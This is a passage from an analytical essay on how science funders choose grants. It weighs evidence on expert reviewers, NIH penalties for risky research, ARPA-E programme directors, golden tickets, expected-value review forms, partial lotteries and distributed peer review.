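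Close experts' scores predicted results, but other reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with them. A funded project that a close expert's score placed one-fifth of the ranking lower went on to receive about 46% fewer citations. (Franzoni and colleagues give 63%, but they read a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on the funding decision, but their scores were no better at predicting results.

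Close experts were also generous to proposals in their own area. Funded proposals that received a top score from close experts later earned about a quarter fewer citations than those that received one from other reviewers, after adjusting for field and year. The experts did not generally favour novel proposals, so a taste for risky work probably does not explain the gap. They may overestimate the importance of their own area or be trying to win money for it.

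Franzoni and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that experts are accurate when they say no but make large errors when they say yes. They ranked scores among all applicants but could rank results only among funded projects. Close experts gave 61% of the funded proposals they reviewed a score in the best fifth, but only a fifth of funded projects can be in the best fifth by results, so even a perfect reviewer would appear to overrate many of them. The claim about saying no is even weaker, because only 14 of the 682 scores that close experts gave to funded proposals were in the worst two-fifths.

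By contrast, an earlier study by Li, summarised by Franzoni and colleagues, found that NIH panels whose members knew an applicant's work were better at identifying strong proposals but no better at identifying weak ones. Both studies suggest that knowing the area helps. But funders choose reviewers partly for their expertise, and proposals on mainstream topics may be easier to predict and easier to match with an expert.

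A randomised experiment could distinguish between these explanations. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered plan to randomly assign reviewers to proposals close to their own work or further from it. The reviewers would predict outcomes such as publications, citations and mentions in policy documents, and Franzoni could compare their predictions with what happened. The plan called for at least 490 evaluations, with data collection ending in early 2026.

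### Can panels judge a speculative field?

Hardly any of this evidence concerns choices between fields. An NIH percentile compares an application only with others that the same panel reviewed, so a field with excellent proposals and a field with mediocre ones would both have an application at the 5th percentile. Li and Agha also compared grants only within panels, so their method would not detect a difference even if the research in one panel's area were worth ten times as much as the research in another's.

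The Novo Nordisk data come closer, because the reviewers scored proposals both inside and outside their own areas. They support Weinberg's worry that experts are poor judges of how much money their own field deserves. Suppose two fields each submit ten equally good proposals to a panel that can fund ten. If the panel's only close expert works in the first field and gives each of its proposals an extra point, that field could win nearly every grant. But the extra point would not change the order of the proposals within the field. A funder can therefore make better use of close experts by asking them to rank proposals within a field and setting the field's budget another way.

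Finding suitable reviewers is harder in a small field. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that good reliability takes at least eight reviewers. If a speculative field has 30 active researchers and 15 of them apply for a grant, most of the other 15 may be their collaborators or rivals. Reviewers whose own work is less closely related have less of a stake, but in the Novo Nordisk data their scores predicted nothing measurable. A low score from such a reviewer is therefore weak evidence against a speculative proposal, and a funder should discount a high score from someone who works on the same problem.

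The evidence also comes mostly from established medical research, where reviewers have seen many earlier projects succeed and fail. Reviewers may predict less well in speculative fields, where they have fewer examples to learn from. But proposals in a new field may vary more in quality, and large differences are easier to see. Li and Agha counted only papers published within five years of the grant, which may be too soon for a speculative field to show results.

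Until someone tests this, a funder can reasonably let reviewers reject seriously flawed proposals and pick out the occasional exceptional one, but it should pay less attention to small differences in score among the rest. Li and Agha estimate that a proposal at the 14th percentile receives, on average, only about 9% fewer citations than one at the 8th, so it could easily be the better choice if it costs a little less or addresses a more important problem.

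## Does peer review penalise risk, and what could correct it?

Many scientists believe that review panels punish risk taking. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, remarks that few topics produce as much agreement. If the scientists are right, a funder who relies on panels will miss some of the rare successes that make up most of the return on research. But the belief is hard to test, because funders rarely release the proposals they rejected and there is no agreed measure of a proposal's risk.

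### Which grants does the NIH renew?

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) worked around the missing proposals by studying renewals. When an R01, the NIH's standard research grant, runs out, the scientist can compete to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers from 103,164 R01 cycles between 1980 and 2015 to measure how risky the research in each cycle had been. They then checked whether the NIH renewed the grant, which it did in 45% of cases.

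They used four measures of risk taking, because no single one captures everything that scientists mean by the word.

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | some of its papers get many citations and others get very few | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | later scientists cite one of its papers but not the work that paper built on | 11.1 points lower |
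| Pivoting | its papers combine topics that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | its papers combine topics that appear together in no other grant from the same panel that year | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps remain after adjusting for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution, the panel and the year. The largest gap is about a quarter of the average renewal rate.

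On all four measures, more of the gap comes from the safest grants than from the riskiest. For example, the NIH renewed the least disruptive tenth of grants 8.9 points more often than those in the middle, but the most disruptive tenth only 2.2 points less often. So panels may reward very safe work more than they punish very risky work.

Azoulay and Greenblatt had no data on applications that the NIH rejected the first time. If panels also turn away risky projects at that stage, the full penalty is larger than these figures show. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations, since scientists who take risks may differ from others in unmeasured ways. But they calculate that these differences would have to matter at least as much as everything they adjusted for to fully account for the results.

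A bigger concern is that the measures rely on how the research turned out. The panel could not have known a paper's long-run citations, and a grant with very uneven citations may have been an ordinary project with mixed luck. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which include the clearest failures. A scientist who has moved to a new topic may apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and the missing renewal would look like a penalty for pivoting.

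### Is novelty the problem?

Old lines of research can be risky, as James Allison's was. Novel ideas can also be easy to test. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's highly novel proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which the two could test fairly directly.

The NIH penalised risk but not novelty. It renewed grants more often when their papers combined topics that had first appeared together within the previous three years, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk.

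An earlier experiment, published by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues in 2016, suggests the opposite. They controlled which reviewers saw which research proposals, and the reviewers gave lower scores to the more novel ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt took their definition of novelty from this experiment, so the definition does not explain the conflict. But a panel considering a renewal can see papers from the last round of funding, while Boudreau's reviewers had only a proposal. Reviewers may like novelty once it has produced results. If so, the experiment is more relevant to a speculative field, which usually has few results when its researchers first apply for funding.

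### Is the penalty too large?

Some penalty for risk might be sensible. Scientists can be overconfident about their own projects, and a project that will probably fail doesn't always offer a large payoff if it succeeds. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the NIH's penalty is excessive.

Peer review seems to penalise risk most where funders should tolerate it most. A funder learns most from trying something it knows little about, so it should accept more risk in new areas and from new scientists. But on most of the measures, the penalty was larger for novel research and early-career scientists, and smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. These differences are less certain than the penalty itself, because novelty made a clear difference only for pivoting and standing out, and the sample contained few members of the Academy.

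The other reason is that among the grants the NIH renewed, patents cited research from the riskier ones more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt infer that risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But this could happen without bias. Suppose a panel renews every grant worth at least 5, and that the values of safe grants are spread evenly between 4 and 8 and those of risky grants between 0 and 15. The panel renews 75% of the safe grants, which are worth 6.5 on average, and 67% of the risky ones, which are worth 10 on average. Risky grants have a lower renewal rate and better results, although the standard is the same for both. A better test would compare the safe and risky grants that only just won renewal.

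An essay from the Brookings Institution (2023) divides proposals for supporting more risky research into special programmes and reforms to peer review. The NIH already has special programmes, but in 2021 it made only 106 awards through them, equal to 1.4% of the number of ordinary R01-type awards. Any large change would therefore have to come from how the NIH awards its ordinary grants.

### Counting disagreement in a proposal's favour

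The NIH ranks proposals by average score, which favours a proposal that everyone quite likes over one that some reviewers love and others dislike. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would make the same choice. They showed 313 biomedical researchers the titles and abstracts of real NIH projects, each with 30 invented review scores, and asked them to rank the projects four at a time.

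The researchers cared most about the average, but they also liked disagreement. They were willing to give up 0.1 points of average score for one more unit of variance. Here are three of the score combinations from the experiment, on a scale where 9 is best:

| Project | Average score | Variance | Average + 0.1 × variance | Rank by average | Rank with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 | 9.5 | 7.25 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
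| B | 6.3 | 3.3 | 6.63 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| C | 6.5 | 2.3 | 6.73 | 1 | 2 |

Project C has the highest average score, but the researchers' preferences put Project A first. Applying these preferences to several sets of real and invented scores would change about 5% of funding decisions. Using only the preferences of researchers who worked close to a project's topic would change about 10%, because they liked disagreement more. Researchers who worked further from the topic gave disagreement almost no weight.

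In a separate experiment, 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project with more reviewer disagreement than those they kept. When they could add a project instead, disagreement made no difference. This partly supports former NIH director Francis Collins's argument that tight budgets make review more conservative.

These experiments show what scientists prefer, but not whether controversial projects produce better research. Only 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted took part, and no real money depended on their choices. Disagreement among reviewers may also be weak evidence about a proposal, since they often differ for reasons unrelated to how radical it is.

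When there are few reviewers, the rule can also raise a proposal's score because one of them marked it lower. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 9, 9 and 4. Its average is 7.33 and its variance 8.33, so it scores 8.17. If the third reviewer gives it 1 instead, the average falls to 6.33, but the variance rises to 21.33 and the proposal scores 8.47. The scientists in the experiment never saw a variance that large, because 30 scores between 1 and 9 can't have a variance much above 16. A funder can avoid the problem by using disagreement only to break ties, which Carson and colleagues consider a useful approximation to what the scientists wanted.

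### Letting programme staff decide

A funder could instead let its staff overrule the reviewers. ARPA-E, the US energy agency, hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a programme around a technical goal and invites proposals. Outside experts score them, and applicants can reply to the criticisms. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

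Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E in its first years. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average review scores too low to win funding if the agency had taken only the highest-scoring proposals. That figure would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so they departed from the reviewers' rankings often but not always.

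The directors favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer. An extra point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no clear difference. The directors were also more likely to pick proposals that reviewers called "creative" than others with the same average score. That result could be due to chance, because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words.

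On most early measures, such as publications, patent applications and private investment, the low-scoring projects did about as well as the others. But the study was too small to rule out large differences. Projects with low average scores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way. Projects that the directors had chosen despite a very low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to an application.

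If the two groups did perform equally well, the directors may have seen merits that the reviewers missed, or the scores may have contained so little information that almost any way of overriding them would have worked as well. Results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected could help settle this, but Goldstein and Kearney had none. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

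The National Academies published their second assessment of ARPA-E in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies with an ARPA-E award later gained more patents and investment than companies whose applications failed. According to Grist, the agency's $4 billion of grants has led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents. About 40% of the grants encouraged other companies to try to copy the technology.

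This suggests that ARPA-E works well as a whole, but it doesn't show that its directors choose better than a panel would. The winners had more money than the rejected companies, and the directors picked them because they looked promising, so the winners might have done better under any competent system. The agency also paid for the assessment, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in clean energy, including technologies with ARPA-E funding, and the other oversaw staff who had ARPA-E grants.

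A funder who relies on discretion also needs staff who are willing to take risks. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2022), in *The Risk of Caution*, offered people financial rewards that favoured high-risk research projects, but most still chose safer ones. Those with more personal tolerance for risk were more likely to fund potential breakthroughs. ARPA-E has shifted its hiring towards late-career people and those from national laboratories, and the 2026 committee recommended that it recruit more widely and reward risk taking.

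### Golden tickets

Some foundations have given reviewers a *golden ticket*, which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal even if the others dislike it. Reformers have suggested giving NIH programme officers a similar power. The idea is that a radical proposal may need only one person who understands it, but a single hostile review can prevent it from being funded. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviewers rated it highly.

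Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists pay too much attention to bad reviews and found little sign of it. Changing one score from 5 to 1 hurt a project about as much as changing it from 5 to 9 helped. But a bad review can be decisive even if nobody gives it extra weight. If a funder supports proposals that average at least 7.5, a proposal with three 8s qualifies, but changing one of those scores to a 3 lowers the average to 6.3 and disqualifies it.

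The drawback of golden tickets is that they ignore what the other reviewers know. Suppose that two proposals in every 100 would lead to a breakthrough, and that each reviewer has a 30% chance of strongly backing each of those two and a 5% chance of strongly backing each of the others. With three independent reviewers, about 15 proposals in 100 have at least one strong backer. If the funder awards five grants at random among those 15, it can expect 0.43 breakthroughs. If it gives priority to proposals with more backers, it can expect 0.67. If it chose five at random from all 100, it could expect 0.1.

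In this example, one enthusiastic reviewer is useful evidence, but two are better. Golden tickets make more sense if the enthusiast understands something the others don't. They may also help if each reviewer has only one and must save it for the best proposal they see. Reviewers could also use their tickets before the panel meets. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research showing that reviewers lower their scores after seeing colleagues' criticism more than they raise them after seeing praise.

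A reviewer might also use a golden ticket to direct money to their own area, though the evidence of such favouritism is mixed. In the Novo Nordisk data, close experts were generous to work like their own, but Boudreau's reviewers were harsher on proposals in their own area. ARPA-E's preference for proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer supports golden tickets only indirectly, because a director still made the final choice. The ticket is safest when it controls a small share of the budget, and the funder can later compare its results with those of ordinary grants.

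### Funding people for longer

Some scientists avoid proposing risky work, so review panels never see it. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick awards during the Covid pandemic. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies did not constrain them, for example by pursuing more ambitious projects.

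Longer grants could reduce this caution. A project with a 20% chance of success each year has a 59% chance of producing a result within four years and a 79% chance within seven. A scientist who needs a success to renew a grant therefore has more reason to try such a project with a seven-year grant than with a four-year one.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds scientists rather than particular projects and tolerates early failure. In 2011 Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute's investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new lines of research.

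As Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, this comparison does not show that NIH panels punish risk, because it compares whole systems of support. The institute's investigators had more time, freedom and security, and any of these might explain the difference. The institute may also have recognised promise that a scientist's past record didn't show. A randomised trial that varied only the length of grants would separate these explanations.

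Longer grants also make a funder slower to move into new fields or drop old ones. If it supports 100 scientists at a time, it has 20 places to fill each year with five-year grants, but only ten with ten-year grants. It may also keep paying for poor work, because a bold project that failed and a bad idea can look the same afterwards.

### Asking for probabilities and payoffs

A reviewer who gives a proposal one overall score has to combine its chance of success with the value of that success, and may give too much weight to the chance. In an experiment with invented reviews, *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores better than its strengths did. A funder could avoid this problem by asking reviewers to estimate chance and value separately, then combining the estimates itself.

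Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe how a funder can estimate the value its grant would add to a project. The funder defines the project's possible outcomes, and reviewers estimate each one's value to science and to society, and its probability with and without the grant. The funder then calculates the project's expected value in each case and takes the difference.

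Reviewers rate value from 1 to 10, and each extra point means twice as much impact, so a 10 is worth 32 times as much as a 5. This lets them express the huge differences between ordinary successes and breakthroughs.

The funder has to convert these scores back into impact before multiplying by the probabilities. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of an outcome that scores 10, and another has a 50% chance of an outcome that scores 5. Multiplying the scores directly gives 1.0 and 2.5, so the safer project ranks higher. Converted to impact, the risky project is worth 0.1 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 102 and the safer one 0.5 × 2⁵ = 16. Wu and Dworkin's formulas, taken literally, multiply the scores directly, which would bring back the penalty for risk that they want to remove.

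Their final formula for two outcomes contains another mistake. It subtracts the value of both outcomes whenever both occur, so two certain outcomes worth 50 each would score zero instead of 100.

Even with the right formulas, the method depends on reviewers' guesses about value. On the doubling scale, a reviewer who is three points too generous makes an outcome look eight times as valuable as it is. Wu and Dworkin hope to improve these guesses by checking them against results, so that reviewers learn from their errors. They designed a pilot with the forecasting site Metaculus for a set of life-science proposals, in which a panel of experts would judge the impact of each completed project. Reviewers' probability estimates are fairly easy to check if the funder defines the outcomes well. Their value estimates are harder to check, because the panel could share their mistaken views of what matters.

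In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) registered a field experiment on a similar review form. Three reviewers of each proposal would use the funder's standard form. A fourth would list the project's possible outcomes, with a value and a probability for each, before filling in the standard form. The plan was to collect 532 reviews of 133 proposals and compare which proposals each method would fund.

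Two features of the design could make the results hard to interpret. The new form goes to whichever reviewer joins last, who may differ from the earlier ones, for instance by being busier. The new ranking also relies on one reviewer per proposal, while the standard ranking averages three. Since single reviews are noisy, the two rankings would differ considerably even if the choice of form had no effect. Giving the new form to two of the four reviewers, chosen at random, would solve both problems.

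## Would a lottery choose as well for less?

Even with better review forms and golden tickets, some scientists must write proposals and others must judge them. If small differences in score mean little, a funder could avoid some of this work with a *partial lottery*, a random draw among proposals that have passed a quality check. How much work this would save depends on why scientists spend so long on proposals.

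### What a competition costs

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) collects studies that found writing one proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. With success rates of 10% to 25%, applicants spend 100 to 500 days writing for every funded project. An Australian study estimated that applicants bear 85% of the cost of a competition, while reviewing accounts for 10% and administration for 5%. Most of these figures rely on scientists' own reports of their time, which may be inaccurate.

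A competition has no net financial gain if it costs as much as it awards. In one private call in computer science, 1,090 applicants competed for two awards worth $120,000 in total. An average cost of just $110 per application would have used up the whole sum.

### A contest that eats its own prize

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use a model from economics to explain how research is lost when scientists spend time writing proposals. Each scientist has an idea of scientific value v and decides how strong a proposal, x, to write. In their main example, the lost research is worth x²/v. A strong proposal is therefore easier to write about a good idea, which is why the funder can learn about ideas from proposals. Scientists recover a share k of this loss because writing sharpens their ideas.

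Winning is worth v plus any private reward v₀, such as a promotion. If a proposal of strength x wins with probability η(x), the scientist chooses x to maximise

(v₀ + v)η(x) − (1 − k)x²/v.

The chance of winning depends on what everyone else writes. Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly, there are no private rewards, and the funder can support 15% of scientists. In the example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, good ideas are rarer than bad ones, and the best 15% are worth at least 0.71. Winners must write proposals strong enough that a scientist with an idea worth just under 0.71 would rather stay out than match them. That scientist would have to give up research worth about 0.71 to write such a proposal. Better ideas take less effort to write up, but even a scientist with an idea worth 1 gives up research worth 0.50 to compete.

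On average, each grant supports research worth 0.81, but competing for it uses up research worth 0.63, for a net gain of only 0.18. If winning also brings a private reward of 0.25, scientists compete harder and the lost research rises to 0.85, so science would be better off without the competition.

The share k makes no difference to these results, because scientists do more writing when it is more useful. Shorter forms may not save effort for the same reason. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. AI writing tools might not reduce the total effort either. But the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)* describes a Norwegian foundation that cut writing effort by nearly half by asking for full proposals only at a second stage.

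### What a lottery changes

Now suppose the funder admits the best 45% of scientists to a draw and gives grants to a third of them. Applicants then compete for a place in the draw, which is worth only a third as much as a grant. The threshold is also lower, since an idea worth 0.50 now qualifies. Both changes reduce the effort applicants put in.

The first two rows below use Gross and Bergstrom's example, with perfect reviewers and no private rewards. The other two use a more uneven distribution, where one idea in four is worth more than 2 and one in a hundred is worth more than 10. (The share worth more than v is 1/v².)

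| Ideas | Who gets the grants | Value per grant | Research lost per grant | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.25 to 1 | Best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Worth 0.25 to 1 | A third of the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| A few worth far more | Best 15% | 5.16 | 1.72 | 3.44 |
| A few worth far more | A third of the best 45% | 2.98 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the lottery funds worse research but produces a larger net gain. They prove that the net gain per grant depends only on the share of scientists admitted to the draw, not on how many win. So a lottery, unlike a competition, doesn't have to become less efficient as money gets scarcer.

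The result reverses in favor of a competition when a few ideas are far better than the rest, because finding them is worth the extra effort. A lottery can still be better when returns are heavy-tailed if the ideas look similarly promising in advance. The last two rows assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers can't tell which of the best 45% are exceptional, a competition loses its main advantage. Noisy reviewing also makes a competition less wasteful, since applicants have less reason to polish their proposals when the panel can't see the difference.

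The example favours an even more radical policy, a draw among all scientists, which would gain 0.50 per grant because nobody would have to write a competitive proposal. But the example assumes a fixed set of ideas, the worst of which is still worth a quarter of the best. If a real funder gave a ticket to anybody who asked, people with worthless ideas would ask too.

Gross and Bergstrom also consider a compromise in which better proposals get better odds, much like Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's biased lottery. It falls between a competition and a simple draw in both quality and cost.

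### Searching a landscape

A lottery might also fund research that reviewers would never choose. Philosophers study this with *epistemic landscapes*, which Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon introduced in 2009. Each point on these maps is a possible project, similar projects are close together, and a point's height is how important the project's findings would be. Simulated scientists move around the map looking for high points.

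In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists decide for themselves where to move on a landscape where height represents a project's value. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder. Each scientist works on a project for two to seven years, adds its value to the total, and then applies for funding to move to the highest neighbouring point. New applicants appear at random places, and about a fifth of all applicants get funding. Completing a project reduces its remaining value to zero. In some runs, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill somewhere else.

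Avin compared several ways of choosing applicants over 50 simulated years:

- peer review, which rejects any project more than two steps from past or present work and picks the highest of the others
- a lottery among all applicants
- a mixture, which gives half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among the projects that reviewers can't see
- an all-knowing funder, which always picks the highest points

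On maps of at least 100 by 100 points, the lottery did better than peer review. When discoveries also reshaped the map, it did about as well as the all-knowing funder, which knew each project's current value but not how it would change. The lottery kept its advantage over peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps, while the mixture kept an advantage even when they could see four or five.

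Random choice therefore helps most when a field has many different approaches, reviewers can judge only familiar ones, and discoveries change what is worth doing next. Speculative fields often seem to fit this description, but the model also makes assumptions that favour random choice. Its reviewers reject every unfamiliar project, whereas real reviewers may recognise some good ones. Its scientists are all equally able, so picking the best people gains nothing. Most importantly, it makes exploration easy by assuming that newcomers propose projects across the whole range of approaches. If real applicants stay close to the work they trained in, a lottery won't produce much exploration.

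### How funders draw lots

More than a dozen funders have tried partial lotteries, with 11 new cases since 2022, according to 冯 (2026), in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* feature. Individual grants range from a few thousand dollars to over $1 million. The designs differ in how much they leave to chance.

| Funder | What reviewers do | What the draw decides |
|---|---|---|
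| Swiss National Science Foundation | Score every proposal | Near-ties at the funding line |
| Volkswagen Foundation, "Experiment!" | Choose 15 to 20 favourites and check the rest | An equal number of further grants |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, trial | Sort proposals into yes, no and a grey zone | Grants in the grey zone |
| British Academy, small grants | Say only whether a proposal is good enough | Every grant |
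| German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education | Judge full proposals after the draw | Who may submit a full proposal |

The Swiss foundation, which distributes about $1 billion a year, adopted its method in 2022. A statistical model gives each proposal a range of possible ranks instead of a single one. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) explains that when proposals' ranges cross the funding line, the panel may draw lots among them or reject them all. The draw can't do much harm, because it includes only proposals that can't be separated by their scores. It also can't save much, since applicants still write full proposals and the panel still scores them.

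The German design saves the most. Applicants first describe their project in no more than 1,500 characters, and a lottery then picks 500 of them to submit a full proposal, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review.

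In Gross and Bergstrom's model, holding the draw before the review doesn't change the quality of the winning proposals. Suppose there are 100 applicants for 15 grants. The funder could review everybody and draw 15 winners from the best 30, or draw 50 applicants at random and fund the best 15. Either way, the winners come from the top 30% of the proposals reviewed, and the applicants' effort per grant is the same. But reviewers read only half as many proposals if the draw comes first.

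### What happened when they did

The British Academy began its trial in 2022, with grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest round covered by *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025). About 60% of applications pass the quality check. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so if the usual share passed, each application that passed had roughly a one-in-three chance in the draw.

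The rise in applications is good for access, but it tends to increase the total time spent applying. If applications go from 600 to 1,100, the average applicant has to spend 45% less time to keep the total from rising. The Academy hoped to save applicants time, but its published results don't measure whether it did.

Scholars of Asian heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of winners before the trial, and 19% of applicants and 17% of winners afterwards. The gap stayed at about two points, so their share of winners rose mostly because more of the applicants were of Asian heritage, rather than because selection was fairer. They may have applied more because they expected better odds from a draw, but there was no comparison group, so other changes since 2022 may also have contributed.

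From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme drew lots among all eligible proposals, including the jury's favourites. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that 60% of projects led to publications, whether the jury or the draw had chosen them. The foundation concludes that diversity did not reduce quality. But the programme funded only 183 projects in total, so the margin of error on this comparison is at least 14 percentage points either way. Counting the projects that published anything is also a weak test of a programme for risky ideas, where a few large successes might matter most.

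Women submitted one in six winning proposals before the draw and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. The draw helped early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation designed a better test, a three-year trial in which committees would judge the same applications twice, once in the usual way and once with a grey zone and a draw (Oddershede 2022, *Experimenting with grant awarding procedures*). The foundation could then compare the projects that each method selected. The schemes chosen for the trial received 518 applications and made 87 grants in 2020. At that rate, each method would select about 260 projects over three years, many of them the same, so even this design could detect only large differences in quality.

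### Objections

The most serious objection is that a draw can reject an excellent proposal and fund a mediocre one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this can happen in a draw among everyone above a threshold, even when one proposal is clearly better. The extra NIH grants of 2009 produced top papers much less often than ordinary grants did, which suggests that the loss could be substantial. A funder can limit the loss by funding outstanding proposals directly, as the Volkswagen and Novo Nordisk foundations do, but then applicants have a reason to compete for those places.

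虎嗅网 reports that some philosophers of science object to lotteries because a project's value depends on the methods it builds on and the problems it addresses, which experts can judge but a lottery doesn't take into account. This is a good argument against a pure lottery. In a partial lottery, experts first reject projects that fit badly with existing knowledge, but the draw still ignores any differences in fit among the rest.

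Critics also worry that taxpayers won't accept their money being allocated by luck. Supporters usually reply that existing decisions already depend heavily on luck, and that an open draw is more honest. Researchers seem willing to accept a draw. In the Volkswagen survey, 92% of respondents, all of whom had won grants, said the procedure promotes equal opportunities. The head of the British Academy reports that rejected applicants have also been more accepting, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

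One Volkswagen winner said that his university did not care whether a grant came from a draw. This is reassuring for winners, but it weakens Gross and Bergstrom's hope that universities might stop treating grants as a measure of success if luck openly played a part in awarding them. That change would reduce the private rewards that drive excessive effort.

Applicants may also lose feedback, which DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, lists as a drawback of a pure lottery. Schweiger and colleagues doubt that feedback improves proposals, and cite a study in which resubmitted proposals were less likely to win than new ones. But the resubmitted proposals had already failed once, so they may have been weaker to begin with. A British Academy reviewer who only answers yes or no could still write a few sentences of advice, though this would take some time.

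### Letting applicants review each other

When reviewing is unreliable, funders could turn to a lottery, but Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, thinks it equally legitimate to look for better ways of reviewing. He helped to evaluate one, in which each applicant to a funding call also scores some of the other proposals. Astronomers were the first to use this method, to allocate telescope time.

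*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a 2024 trial in which applicants to a humanities and social sciences call reviewed each other's proposals. Each applicant scored four or five proposals while an ordinary panel judged the same call, and the foundation promised to fund the choices of both. The two methods chose partly different projects. Stafford's team calculated that repeating the applicants' review with different assignments would very probably have produced different winners. RoRI reports that about 74% of respondents trusted the process to be fair and 70% expected it to find more adventurous projects than a panel would.

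Stafford adds that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking. The average of independent scores stabilizes with enough reviews, so he may mean that a stable ranking would take more reviews than any funder could collect. Hesselberg's Norwegian data suggest that good reliability would take two or three times as many reviews as the Volkswagen applicants provided.

Stafford's team found no sign that applicants gave their rivals low scores, the obvious danger of distributed review, and doing so would usually gain an applicant little. If 100 equally good applicants compete for ten grants, one who eliminates all five rivals whose proposals they review raises their own chance only from 10% to 10.5%. But if ten applicants compete for two grants, eliminating five rivals doubles their chance from 20% to 40%. Distributed review is therefore most vulnerable in small fields, where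 outside reviewers are also hardest to find.

UK Research and Innovation has tried distributed review on fellowships in the social science of AI. Stafford thinks it suits calls like this one, where applicants know enough to judge each other's work, or calls that require proposals to make sense across disciplines. He is less sure about a call open to all of medicine or economics. Distributed review also saves less work than a lottery, because applicants still write full proposals and then have to read several more.

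### Could a funder draw lots between fields?

All of these lotteries choose between proposals. Those that cover several fields also affect each field's share, but only as a side effect. Suppose historians submit 300 proposals and linguists 100, and 60% of each pass the quality check. A draw for 40 grants will on average give history 30 and linguistics 10. If the history reviewers pass 90% instead, history's average rises to about 33. This is the proportional rule again, and it rewards fields whose reviewers are lenient.

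A funder would need a list of fields before it could draw between them directly. If neuroscience appeared as three fields and quantum technologies as one, neuroscience would have three tickets. The funder would also need to decide which fields were good enough to enter, whether to give them equal odds, and how long to fund the winners.

Even then, drawing lots would usually be worse than dividing the money, because a funder can split a budget between two fields even though half a grant is often too little for a project. Suppose two equally promising fields have each received £10 million, the funder has £20 million more, and returns are logarithmic. Splitting the money adds 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 units of benefit, while giving it all to one field adds ln 3 = 1.10. A draw makes more sense if each field needs the full £20 million to achieve anything, as with Kitcher's methods that need many workers.

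A lottery could also help a funder learn what extra money achieves. If the funder gave extra money to randomly chosen fields, it could compare them with the others without worrying that it had picked the ones most likely to succeed anyway. But with 20 fields, half of them given extra money, it could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. With 200 narrow topics split the same way, it could detect effects as small as about 0.4 standard deviations, though heavy-tailed results would make both comparisons harder. Closely related topics also share discoveries, so the topics without extra money would benefit from it too, and the experiment would underestimate its value.

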